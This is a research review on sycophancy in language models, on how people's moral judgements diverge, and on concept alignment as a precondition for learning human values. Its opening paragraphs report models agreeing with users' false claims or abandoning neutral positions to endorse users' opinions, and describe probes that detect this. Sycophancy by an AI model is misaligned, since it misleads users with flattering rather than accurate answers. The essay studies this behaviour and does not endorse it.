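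On these easy questions, the model almost never agreed with a false claim unless the researchers changed its internal state. On harder questions about common misconceptions, about half of its answers agreed with misinformation from the user. When a model agrees with a false claim despite having the knowledge to reject it, the failure is in its behaviour. But the researchers didn't test for that knowledge on the harder questions, so some of these answers may have come from gaps or errors in the model's knowledge.

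In this study, though, the claims a model agrees with are always false when the agreement is sycophantic and true when it is genuine. An internal signal for false statements would therefore separate the two perfectly, even if the model had no concept of sincerity. People distinguish them by motive. Someone who praises their boss's good plan only to get a promotion is still flattering the boss, even though the praise is true. To test the human distinction, researchers would need cases in which a model agrees with a true claim only because the user made it.

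In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) trained a probe to recognise when a model gave in to a user about facts. They then tested it on opinions, which have no correct answer, using cases in which the model gave up a neutral position and endorsed the user's opinion. In Gemma 3 12B, this probe scored 0.91 on opinions, and a probe trained on opinions scored 0.93. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 0.61 and 0.92. Gemma seems to represent giving in on facts and on opinions much more similarly than Llama does, so models of similar size may differ in how they separate the two kinds of sycophancy.

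### Where people themselves disagree

People often agree more closely on a verdict than on the reason for it. In Liga and colleagues' study, the five annotators' agreement on which version of a phrase was better was 0.977, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement was only 0.738 on whether the difference was a matter of morality, prudence, manners, taste or evidence, or didn't concern anyone's conduct. The researchers dropped 15 pairs in which a second standard seemed as relevant as the intended one. A model, or another person, could therefore match people's verdicts but sort the reasons differently.

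Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found something similar when they had two people read 100 pieces of advice from models and record whom each piece blamed. The two agreed on 88.7% of cases when deciding only whether the advice blamed the narrator, but on 66.1% when choosing among five verdicts, such as "everyone is at fault". They were interpreting advice, not judging the disputes themselves, but the result is a reason not to expect a model to agree perfectly with people on the finer verdicts.

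Human judgements also varied more when Schröder and colleagues reworded their scenarios. The average standard deviation among raters rose from 1.58 to 2.23. For the campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners, it was 2.93 on a scale from -4 to 4, so raters disagreed strongly even though their average was -1.35. Some may think that prisons are too harsh, and others may have misread the scenario. GPT-4o-mini's rating of 3.81 is far from the average, but it may be close to some raters' scores.

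Models can also match people's verdicts while explaining the behaviour differently. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compares models with two samples, of 125 and 742 people, who had judged events in a workplace team. The models resembled people more in their moral judgements than in the motives they attributed. This matters for lying and flattery, because two cases often differ only in motive.

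### Does sharing concepts help a model learn values?

If people's values depend on their concepts, a system with different concepts may misunderstand what people want. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that people and AI systems need to agree on concepts before they can agree on values.

Their earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), gives a formal version of the argument. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from what they do. Suppose a cyclist rides around a park because she doesn't know about the path through it. A system that assumes she knows about the path will conclude that she dislikes the park. The paper shows how ignoring a person's concepts can cause systematic mistakes like this, and proposes that the system infer her concepts and values together. This is a good argument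 that concepts matter, but it applies to any mismatch, broad or fine.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether human-like similarity judgements help a system learn values. They collected people's value judgements of actions described in words, and similarity judgements from both people and language models. Each system learned through a multi-armed bandit task, in which it repeatedly chose an action and received a reward based on people's judgement of it. Systems with more human-like similarity judgements explored more safely and generalised better, both for morality and for ten aspects of human values, including fairness and honesty.

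Similarity helps because it lets the system learn about one action from another. Suppose the system predicts the value of trapping rats by averaging the values of two actions it already knows, trapping stray cats (-3) and clearing weeds (1), with more weight on the more similar action. If it judges similarity mostly by wording, it might give the cats a weight of 0.9 and the weeds 0.1, and predict -2.6. If it treats rats and weeds as pests, the weights might be 0.4 and 0.6, and the prediction would be -0.6. People's rating in Schröder and colleagues' study was 1.24, so the second system would still be wrong, but it would learn faster and do less harm while learning.

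Wynn and colleagues compared similarity judgements as a whole, not separately for broad and narrow kinds of action, so their result doesn't show which level matters most for learning values. An overall score can also be high even if a system misjudges the pairs that matter. Schröder and colleagues' 30 original scenarios and 30 reworded ones form 1,770 possible pairs, only 30 of which match a scenario with its own rewording. A system could get the similarity of all 30 wrong and still agree with people about more than 98% of the pairs.
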